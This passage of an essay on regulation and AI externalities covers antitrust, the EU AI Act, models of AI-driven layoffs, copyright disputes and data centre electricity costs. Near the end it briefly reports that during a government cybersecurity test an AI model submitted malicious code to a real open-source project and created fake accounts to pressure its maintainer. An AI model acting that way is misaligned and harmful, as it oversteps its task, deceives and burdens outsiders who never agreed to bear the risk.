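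One part of the design favoured incumbents, as Stigler's theory would predict. Existing power stations received nearly all their allowances free, while new plants had to buy theirs. This large gift probably helped to get the law through Congress. It did less harm than a ban on new plants would have done, because an efficient newcomer could still enter the market by buying allowances.

### Laws that are openly about competition

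Competition law is the clearest exception to the idea that governments regulate externalities. When prosecutors break up a price-fixing ring, they protect its customers, who are parties to the sale. The United States has done this since 1890, though not steadily. By Cole and Ohanian's count, the Justice Department brought 57 new antitrust cases between 1935 and 1939 and 223 in the next five years, after Roosevelt had changed his mind about cartels. Europe has similar laws, and the EU has added the Digital Markets Act, which places duties on the largest online platforms in advance.

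These laws are mostly meant to keep markets open, so they contradict only the narrow reading of the principle. The Robinson–Patman Act of 1936 is harder to defend. It forbids suppliers from charging competing shops different prices for the same goods if this may harm competition, unless the lower price reflects lower costs or matches another supplier's offer. A lawyer for the wholesale grocers drafted the original bill, and its main target was chain stores such as A&P.

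Suppose a drinks company charges a supermarket chain $8 a case and a corner shop $10. If delivery to the chain costs $2 less per case, the difference is lawful. Otherwise, the shop may have a legal claim, in effect a demand for equal rules. But the company can comply by charging everyone $10, in which case the chain's customers pay more and the shop's customers gain nothing. The shop's complaint is stronger if the chain won its discount by threatening to drop the supplier, because then the problem is the chain's market power.

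Officials had largely lost faith in the law by the 1980s. The Federal Trade Commission brought no new case under it from 2000 until December 2024, when it sued Southern Glazer's, the country's largest distributor of wine and spirits. It sued PepsiCo a month later. In May 2025, under new leadership, the commission dropped the PepsiCo case but continued the one against Southern Glazer's. Regulators can evidently leave a law unused for two decades and then enforce it again when politicians regain an interest in small shops.

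### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, looks at first like another exception. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve its internal market. The first recital in the Act's preamble gives the same purpose, and the third says that different national rules on AI could fragment the market. Another recital says the rules should apply equally to European and foreign providers, to ensure a "level playing field".

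Most of the Act's duties concern harm. It bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. Companies that build AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit must manage its risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce dangers to the public.

The mismatch arises because the EU can act only where its treaties give it power, and they contain no general power to make technology safe. Its lawmakers therefore regulate many risks through the internal market, and Article 114 requires the European Commission to aim for a high level of health, safety, environmental and consumer protection when it proposes such laws. The Act relies on a second article, on data protection, for some limits on police use of AI. American lawmakers have used the commerce power that failed in *Schechter*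 in a similar way. Congress relied on it in 1964 to forbid hotels and restaurants to turn away Black customers, although nobody thinks its main aim was to keep trade flowing smoothly.

So the legal basis is poor evidence that the AI Act exists to protect fair competition. But the Act does not target only externalities either. When a chatbot manipulates its user, the harm is an internality because it falls on the user rather than a third party, and a ban on discriminatory hiring software rests on the applicant's rights.

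The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. Most duties on high-risk systems were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. One reason it gave was that technical standards were late.

### How far the record supports the principle

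The principle does not describe how governments generally regulate, though it fits some periods and fields much better than others. From the late 1970s the United States dismantled rules that shielded airlines, trucking and railways from competition, while it kept or strengthened its rules on pollution. But the share of American workers who need a licence to do their job has risen from under 5% in the early 1950s to more than a fifth. Some of those licences, such as those for surgeons, protect the public from incompetence, but it is harder to justify florists' licences, which Louisiana required for decades, on those grounds.

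Executive Order 12866 gives American agencies official guidance on when to regulate, but they follow it inconsistently, according to *Rules for Robots*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute proposal that AI rules should start from a proven market failure.

Recent American action on AI fits the description better, at least in its stated reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security, and lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, discuss this alongside new state laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They want Congress to create an agency that would enforce both safety and competition. On Yandle's account, though,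 the stated reason for a rule doesn't establish whom it benefits.

The record gives more support to the principle as a prescription, though less than its defenders might hope. The airline evidence is the best because unregulated routes existed alongside regulated ones, and it shows that passengers paid heavily to protect incumbents. The sulphur programme shows that limiting a harm can be worth many times its cost. But it is one of the most successful environmental programmes anywhere, and a fair test would also include the scrubber rule, which addressed the same externality much less efficiently. An external cost justifies looking for a remedy, but a badly designed remedy can waste most of the gain.

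Stigler's theory is also an argument against the principle itself. If industries bend regulators to their purposes, firms can use a government's broad powers over external harms against their rivals. Someone persuaded by this might want fewer regulations of every kind. The sulphur programme suggests a less drastic answer, because its officials counted tons and allowances and had little say over which firms survived. They could work this way because a monitor in a chimney can measure sulphur. When harm is harder to measure directly, officials have to use more judgement, and firms have more to gain by influencing it.

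The codes complicate the case for rejecting every rule made in the name of fairness. The poultry code fixed prices, but it also banned the employment of children under 16 and shortened the working week. In the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, Congress brought back national limits on child labour and working hours, but not minimum prices for goods or limits on butchers' choice of chickens. The Act gave workers much of what they had wanted from the codes.

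## Jobs and creative work displaced by AI

On the reasoning so far, a translator who loses clients to a cheaper translation program is in the same position as the Gloucester schoolmasters of 1410. Anyone who wants to treat this loss as a harm like kiln smoke has to show how it differs from ordinary competition. Some economists answer that laid-off workers are also customers, so each firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales. Authors and artists answer that the software competing with them was trained on their work.

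### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model the argument about customers in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, an industry has N firms of equal size. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for c, so automating the task saves s = w − c. Firms start with the tasks easiest to automate. A firm that has automated a share α of its tasks pays kα to fit AI to the next one, where k measures the friction.

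Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry sales worth

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of this, and its rivals bear the rest. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task, minus its own lost sales, equals the cost of fitting AI to it:

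α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. The cost of integrating AI into each further task rises in proportion to the share already automated, reaching $100 at full automation. Each automated task then saves $70 before integration costs and reduces the industry's sales by $35. With very many firms, each bears almost none of that loss, so it automates until integrating the next task costs $70, which happens at 70% of tasks. If the firms acted together, they would count the full loss and stop at 35%. With only two firms, each bears $17.50 of the loss per task it automates and stops at 52.5%.

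| For a firm with 100 tasks | Share automated | Change in profit | Income of its workers, including those displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | $0 | $10,000 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +$613 | $7,550 |
| Two competing firms | 52.5% | +$459 | $6,325 |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | $0 | $5,100 |

With very many firms, competition eliminates their entire gain from AI. Each firm earns what it would have earned without it, and its workers have lost almost half their income.

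A firm can't escape by holding back, because it would still lose sales to its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings as well. An agreement would be hard to keep, since each firm gains by breaking it and can't easily see how much the others have automated. A pact covering half the firms in a large industry would bring its members down only to 52.5%. The remedy that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend is a corrective tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on rivals:

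τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

The right tax is $17.50 a task with two firms and almost $35 with very many, and in both cases it reduces automation to 35%. A tax on profits would not work, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still tries to maximize that profit. A universal basic income would support people's spending but would not change how much a firm saves from its next layoff. Retraining helps because it raises η. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, ℓ would become negative and the right tax would be a subsidy.

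### What the result depends on

In the basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before, and they sell all of it. The lost spending appears entirely as lower prices, so it is a pecuniary effect. The 35% benchmark is also the rate a cartel would choose. A price war reduces firms' joint profits too, and nobody thinks customers need a tax to stop it. When they extend the model to more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a dollar-based measure understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

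However, automation is not worthwhile in this example even with the buyers' gain included. On the first task, the firm saves $70 and its worker loses $70 of income, while sellers lose what buyers gain from the lower price. Society gains nothing, so the money spent on integration is wasted, because the worker is idle rather than because a customer is lost. The result is worse if taxpayers provide the $30 that the worker recovers.

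That waste depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover, and the 30% is only an illustration. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling Pennsylvania firms kept earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. If workers recover 75% of their pay, ℓ falls to $12.50 and the firms' joint optimum rises to 57.5%, much closer to the competitive 70%. The worker then loses $25 on each task, while the firm saves $70 before integration costs.

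Owners in the basic model spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend some, the gap narrows but doesn't close. With two firms whose owners spend half their profits in the industry, automation falls from 52.5% to about 47%. With very many firms, automation stays at 70%, because the last task automated costs as much to integrate as it saves, leaving the owner no extra profit to spend.

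However, money that leaves one industry stays in the economy. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) makes this point against a widely read scenario in which AI layoffs push unemployment to 10% by 2028. Every dollar of output is income to somebody, and owners either spend their income or save it. Their savings pay for investment, including hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres. This is the most serious objection to the model, although the article appeared shortly before the model did.

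In an appendix, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept much of that objection. If owners save more, interest rates fall until somebody borrows the money and spends it. That spending replaces the lost sales, and the case for the tax disappears. They argue that the loss is real when interest rates are too close to zero to fall far enough, or when displaced workers can't borrow against their future pay.

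Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, modelled the whole economy and reached a similar view. In their model, AI shifts income from workers, who spend all of it, to capitalists, who like to accumulate wealth. If the central bank does nothing, the economy can enter a slump, with output falling while productivity rises. If the bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, AI produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before.

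Automation creates two difficulties for the central bank. It reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages, and if employers can't easily cut pay, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to hire and raise their incomes. They stress that they are not predicting a slump.

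The United States was not short of spending in the autumn of 2026. Unemployment was 4.1% in October and annual inflation was 3.8%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A central bank facing that much inflation has little reason to hold interest rates near zero. The case for taxing AI to protect demand applies to a possible future economy, and even then lower interest rates or lower labour taxes might deal with weak demand first.

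Wages are fixed in the basic model, and letting them fall also weakens the result. If wages fell to $60, AI would save only $30 a task. With very many firms, 30% of tasks would then be automated, although 9% would maximise the firms' joint profit. That gap is 21 percentage points instead of 35. If wages fell to AI's cost of $30, firms would stop automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this would hardly be a success, since the workers who kept their jobs would earn little more than the machines cost.

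The model also assumes that spending on the industry depends on people's incomes and not on its prices, so it leaves out customers who spend more on a service when it becomes cheaper. If AI made legal letters much cheaper, people who have never hired a lawyer might start paying for them, and law firms might have more work for people as well as for software. Economic Forces gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Teller jobs declined later, as customers moved online, so rising demand can postpone job losses without preventing them.

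### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) offer a better-supported argument for slowing automation. Displaced workers earn little while they search or retrain, and more once they find a new occupation. They would like to borrow in the meantime, but few banks lend to unemployed people on the basis of expected future earnings.

A firm that can automate now or in five years compares its profits at the two dates using the market interest rate. A worker who can't borrow would give up far more future income to have income now than that rate implies. The firm has no reason to take this into account, so it automates too early. The harm works through wages, but it is one of the missing-market cases that Greenwald and Stiglitz identified. Unlike the effect on rivals' sales, it arises even when there is only one firm.

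Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the American economy, including the path of wages in different occupations since 1980. In the model, the best policy is a tax on investment in automation that begins at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. Half of the transition to automation takes 22 years with the tax and 16 without it. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

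In the example above, a tax of $35 a task would more than double the $30 price of using AI, whereas Beraja and Zorzi's tax is small and temporary and brings a modest gain. A government that could get money directly to displaced workers while they need it would have no reason to tax automation on these grounds. But Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the gains from the tax would take wage supplements worth about $20,000 for the average worker whose job is automated, and the total would far exceed what the United States budgets for its programme for workers displaced by trade.

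Beraja and Zorzi note that this argument could also apply to offshoring or any other change that displaces workers. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) calculate temporary taxes for both automation and import competition from China, and conclude that Colombia should have opened its markets more gradually in 1990. They are concerned with how gains and losses are distributed. A government that slows AI for these reasons therefore needs to explain why it would not also slow a new supermarket chain that puts shops out of business just as quickly. It could answer that AI affects many more occupations at once, so displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to, but that is a prediction about the labour market that evidence can support or undermine.

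### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest changes are among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement across the economy, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where AI usually replaces human tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where AI mostly assists people.

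The gap has widened since August 2025 and remains when technology firms are excluded. It shrinks when the comparison accounts for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. National surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll sample. For these reasons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the change.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are not losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more sharply in exposed occupations. Firms there are also ending fewer contracts, and total employment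 does not differ significantly between heavy users of AI and other firms.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. This may be consistent with the payroll findings, because a graduate who can't get work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

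Layoff announcements make AI's effect on jobs look more dramatic, but an employer's stated reason is weak evidence, since investors may prefer to hear about AI than about poor sales. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 75,321 job cuts that American employers announced in November 2026, 71% more than in October. Employers attributed 28% of these cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today, and those employers included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Yet announced cuts for the first eleven months were 41% lower than a year earlier.

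So far, AI seems to be affecting who gets hired more than how many people have work. That causes difficulties for both proposed taxes. A tax office can find layoffs in payroll records, but not the trainees a firm never hired. In Beraja and Zorzi's calculation, the tax helps people already working in automated occupations and slightly harms new generations, while the recent evidence suggests that newcomers are already suffering most of the harm. No one can yet apply the test that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, which is to look for falling profits during mass layoffs. They accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

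### Market dilution in copyright law

Unlike a bank teller, a novelist may be able to complain that an AI developer copied their books, without asking or paying, to train a model that competes with them.

American law permits some copying without permission as fair use. Courts weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect of the copying on the market for the original. Only some lost sales count as harm under this factor, such as those replaced by pirated copies. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a parody, like a hostile review, can destroy demand for a song without doing the kind of harm that copyright law recognises.

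In May 2025, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication report on AI training that described a less familiar kind of loss, which it called market dilution. If a model trained on romance novels produces thousands of new ones, readers will probably buy fewer of the originals, even if no new book copies any old one. The Office thought courts should count this loss under the fourth factor of the fair use test, which covers market harm, but it admitted that this was uncharted territory.

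Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the idea the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. He wrote that the purpose of the Copyright Act was "not to protect authors against competition". The judges in 1410 accepted almost the same argument, though the competition in that case came from a rival master rather than from pupils.

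Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because one person using a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time a writer needs. Chhabria thought market dilution would often make training on copyrighted books unlawful. For example, a famous biography would keep its readers, but lesser-known ones on the same subject might lose theirs, and fewer people would then write biographies. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had concentrated on other arguments and offered no real evidence of dilution.

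Both judges rejected the argument that authors had lost the fees they could have charged for licences to train AI on their books. Authors lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge it, and whether it did was the question the courts had to decide. Any attempt to settle these disputes by adding up authors' losses is circular in the same way.

A developer could train only on books it has licensed and books old enough to be out of copyright, and its model might flood the market with romance novels just as effectively. Novelists would then lose the same sales but have no copyright claim. So even on Chhabria's view, dilution matters only as a consequence of copying that needed permission or an excuse, not as a wrong in itself.

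The best reason to count it is that readers may be harmed. Books are costly to write and cheap to copy, so without copyright too few people might write them. Suppose a novel takes $15,000 of an author's time and earns $20,000. If competition from AI cuts the earnings to $17,000, the author is worse off but still writes the book, and readers have more to choose from. If the earnings fall to $12,000, the author stops writing. Readers then lose a book, and society is worse off if that book would have given them more than $15,000 of value on top of what the AI novels provide. To prove this kind of harm, authors need evidence about books that people no longer write, as well as about falling royalties.

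Music streaming illustrates the difference between competition and fraud. Many services divide a pool of money according to how often people play each song. If a pool of $1 million covers 100 million plays, each play earns one cent. If listeners add 25 million plays of AI-generated songs and the pool stays the same, each play earns 0.8 cents, and human musicians lose a fifth of their income from the pool to competition. But in September 2024 American prosecutors charged a man with using automated accounts to play AI-generated songs he had uploaded, and with collecting more than $10 million in royalties. If the charge is true, he took money from other musicians by deception, because nobody was listening to those songs.

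Courts have mostly based developers' liability on copying, not on competition. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of millions of pirated books, and the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. In November 2025 a Munich court found OpenAI liable because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them. That month the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI because Stability's image model did not store copies of Getty's pictures.

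*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, decided in Delaware in February 2025, gives more weight to competition. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence, largely because Ross meant to replace the product it had copied from, and the case went to appeal. But Ross's tool was not generative AI. A law firm is also unlikely to pay for two such databases, whereas someone who reads an AI novel may well buy another written by a person.

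### Equal rules for people and software

Workers sometimes make a more modest demand, that AI compete with them under the same rules. The law professor Ryan Abbott defended a version of this, which he called legal neutrality, in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). He argued that the law should treat AI and people alike when they do the same things, because different treatment gives firms a reason to choose one over the other that is unrelated to which does the job better.

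This demand for a level playing field raises the same question as the two bakeries. Limits on lorry drivers' hours exist because tired people crash. Applying them to software, which doesn't get tired, would cost money and protect nobody. A therapist's duty of confidentiality protects patients, and patients who confide in a chatbot need that protection just as much. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy on its own. The ban may protect vulnerable people from bad advice, but it also protects licensed therapists from a cheap competitor. Testing the chatbots' safety would separate these two aims better.

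Abbott's stronger example is tax law. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018), he and the tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider argued that American tax law encourages firms to automate even when a machine is no more efficient than a worker. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. They put the rate on software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

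Suppose an accountant would do a job for $100, and taxes raise the employer's cost to $130. Software can do it for $110, untaxed. The firm buys the software and saves $20, but the government loses $30 in revenue, and the job uses $10 more in real resources. The lost revenue is a cost to outsiders, because other taxpayers have to make it up. That cost comes from the tax system, not from any harm done by the software itself, and the government can remove it without restricting AI.

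The real gap is smaller than these rates suggest. Part of the payroll tax pays for the worker's own pension, so it works partly like a compulsory purchase. Firms could already deduct wages from taxable profit immediately when Congress made the same treatment permanent for most equipment in 2025. A well-known argument against taxing machines comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should avoid taxing the goods that firms use in production, because doing so reduces the total output available to share.

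Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada introduced an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and legislators in Geneva proposed taxing automated checkouts. Reducing a subsidy for automation is easier to justify than adding a special tax, because it removes an advantage instead of creating a handicap. Cutting taxes on labour is better still, since it narrows the tax gap between labour and automation without making anything more expensive, although the government must replace the lost revenue. Fornaro and Wolf also recommend cutting taxes on labour, but for a different reason.

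Equal taxes would save the accountant's job in this example, where the person is cheaper than the AI before tax. They would do little for someone whose work AI can do for $30. Abolishing every tax on that person's labour would cut the employer's cost from $130 to $100, but the AI would still cost less than a third as much.

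## Which side effects of AI count as external harm

Lost work is mostly a price effect, but AI also affects people who neither buy it nor compete with it. Whether such an effect is an externality depends on who bears the harm and whether they agreed to bear it. A harm that nobody can measure may still be external, but it cannot be addressed with remedies that require a number, such as a corrective tax.

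| Effect of AI | Who bears the cost | Did they agree? | Can anyone measure it? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke from a data centre's gas turbines | People downwind | No | Fairly well | Externality |
| Higher wholesale electricity prices | Other customers, while power stations gain | No | Roughly, with a model | Pecuniary externality |
| New power lines charged to everyone | Other customers | No | Yes, from utility filings | Cross-subsidy |
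| Cyberattacks using AI | The victims | No | Partly, after the event | Externality |
| Floods of false reports | Whoever has to check them | No | Partly, in hours of work | Externality |
| Biological attack or loss of control | Possibly everyone | No | No, estimates differ enormously | Externality |
| Manipulation by a companion chatbot | The user | Yes, but under a mistake | Partly | Internality |

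A single business can appear in several rows of this table, and a data centre appears in three.

### Smoke from data centres

Some data centre owners bring in temporary gas turbines rather than wait for a grid connection. These emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles that damage people's lungs. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) found that the turbines at one site created a pollution hotspot that crossed a state line. Reuters reported in July 2026 that pollution from an unpermitted power project at Elon Musk's xAI affected Black communities most.

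Pollution from data centres is an external harm, like the kiln smoke in the brick market, but on a larger scale. Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pollution linked to American data centres could impose public health costs of up to $20 billion a year by 2030.

A turbine that powers a data centre does the same damage as one that powers a paper mill, so a limit on turbine emissions should apply to both. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that a separate environmental tax on AI could tax the same harm twice, and they would confine it to damage that no existing tax covers. That might include a drop in neighbours' water pressure where a data centre draws on the same supply.

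The effect of taxing AI's climate damage depends on what the government taxes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that answering 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day emits about 350 tons of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne does about $190 of damage. A tax on queries to cover that damage would raise roughly $60,000 a day, or two thousandths of a cent per query, which no user would notice. But applied to electricity, the same $190 per tonne would add about 7 cents to each kilowatt-hour of average American power, enough to make a developer consider carefully where it gets its power.

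The estimate covers only short chatbot answers, not model training or the much longer work of AI agents. Bornstein and Bedi also cite an International Energy Agency projection that electricity use by data centres worldwide will more than double by 2030, to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours.

### Electricity prices and grid upgrades

Local opponents of data centres often complain about their electricity bills, most loudly in the area served by PJM, which operates the grid for 65 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks, and customers cover the cost. The price of this capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325.00 for 2028/29, according to *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), and a temporary cap kept it from going higher.

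PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centres account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in capacity charges from the latest auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, these capacity charges raised the total cost of wholesale power by about 11%, from $103.40 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour. The estimate leaves out any effect data centres had on the price of the energy itself.

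Much of this money is a transfer from customers to the owners of power stations, since a station that used to earn $28.92 now earns $325 for doing the same job. Faivre and Cen describe rising electricity prices as a likely externality because data centres don't bear the cost they impose on residents. By that test, a new hospital would also harm its neighbours whenever it pushed up the price of power. The higher price is a pecuniary externality, and it is useful because it gives companies a reason to build more power stations.

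Two parts of the cost are real losses, not just transfers of money. PJM usually buys capacity three years ahead, based on forecasts of demand. If a data centre in the forecast never opens, customers may have paid for a power station that nobody needed. And if supply can't keep up with demand, some people lose power that they would have been willing to pay for. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of 371 data centre projects announced in Texas. It estimates that without new power stations or lines, the shortfall would equal 9.5 to 13.4% of the electricity delivered.

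In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, thinks they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. This would put the risk of a bad forecast on the companies whose plans created it, which is a good reason for the change. It would also shield existing customers from an ordinary price rise, which is harder to justify because buying electricity first doesn't give anyone a right to the old price.

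New lines and transformers use up steel, copper and labour, and if the utility spreads their cost across all its customers, the data centre pays only a fraction of what it costs to serve. Suppose a connection costs $60 million and the site is worth $20 million to the company before it pays for the connection. If the company had to pay the full $60 million, it would go elsewhere. If it pays only a tenth, it builds and gains $14 million, but other customers pay the remaining $54 million, leaving society $40 million worse off.

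This is a cross-subsidy, and it distorts a company's decisions as an externality does. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) found that utilities in seven PJM states were charging customers for $4.3 billion of projects approved in 2024 solely to connect data centres. Many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, according to the group's *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills*.

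Disputes have also broken out between states. Maryland's consumer advocate complained to federal regulators that Maryland homeowners will pay an extra $1.6 billion over ten years for grid projects that mainly serve data centres elsewhere (Energy Connects, *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says*, 2026). In July 2026, advocates from five states told the same regulators that their latest order on large customers had failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

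In the model of Texas, the announced projects would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. If data centres paid no share of the transmission charges, the increase would be 1.87 cents. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. But it would also put more gas plants near people's homes, so the lower pecuniary cost could come with more direct harm to those residents.

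People disagree about whether data centres have raised electricity bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that, in American states up to 2024, a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered average household electricity prices by about 0.4%. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large new customer can leave everyone else with a smaller share to pay. The study also found no sign that households were widely subsidising businesses.

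Two of the study's three researchers work at EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, and the study's statistical method relies on a fairly weak link between data centres and the highways planned for each state in 1947. The result is compatible with PJM's figures because the data end before the jump in capacity prices reached customers. The researchers also warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

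The best remedy for a cross-subsidy is a better electricity tariff. Regulators in Ohio now require large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Regulators can set a rule like this without deciding whether AI is good or bad, and it would work just as well for other large electricity users, such as aluminium smelters.

### Misuse, and agents on other people's systems

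In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The losses fell on organisations that had no part in the group's use of the tool.

The hackers deserve the blame, but for regulation it also matters whether the developer could reduce the harm for less than the harm costs. A knife maker can do almost nothing about stabbings, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can look for signs of an attack and close the account, as Anthropic did. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy that the company can't monitor, so it has to take most of its precautions before release.

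Biological misuse is much harder to measure. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help non-experts make biological weapons. Economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. If a model adds a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that bad, the expected cost is $160 million a year, and at one in 1,000 it is $16 billion a year. The harm is external in either case, but nobody can reliably choose between the two probabilities.

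An AI agent can also act against a stranger without a criminal directing it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test with internet access switched on. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

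The maintainer was an outsider, with no contract with Anthropic or the institute. An incident can burden other people even if it causes no damage. People who run free software projects now have more reason to check every contribution for sabotage, and nobody pays them for the extra hours. Both organisations contributed to the risk, since Anthropic trained the model and the institute ran the test with the cyber safeguards off. If such an incident does cause damage, how much each party should pay is a matter for liability law.

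### False information and loss of control

Software maintainers have already lost time to false security reports generated with AI. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that moves data across the internet, and the project used to pay people who reported security flaws. Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and in January 2026 Stenberg ended the payments, citing the large number of AI-generated reports. A false report takes a few seconds to produce and can take a volunteer hours to disprove. Those hours are an external harm because the volunteer loses them and the sender ignores the loss.

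False news, such as a faked video, is a harder case. It can hurt people who never saw it or weren't fooled by it, because an election result binds everyone. But sincere, foolish arguments can also swing elections, and few people want officials to tax them. Faivre and Cen point out that the harm from false news is also hard to trace to any particular output or platform. Better records would help with some of this. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standard, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, which would be more useful for counting frauds and bogus reports than for deciding which opinions count as external harm.

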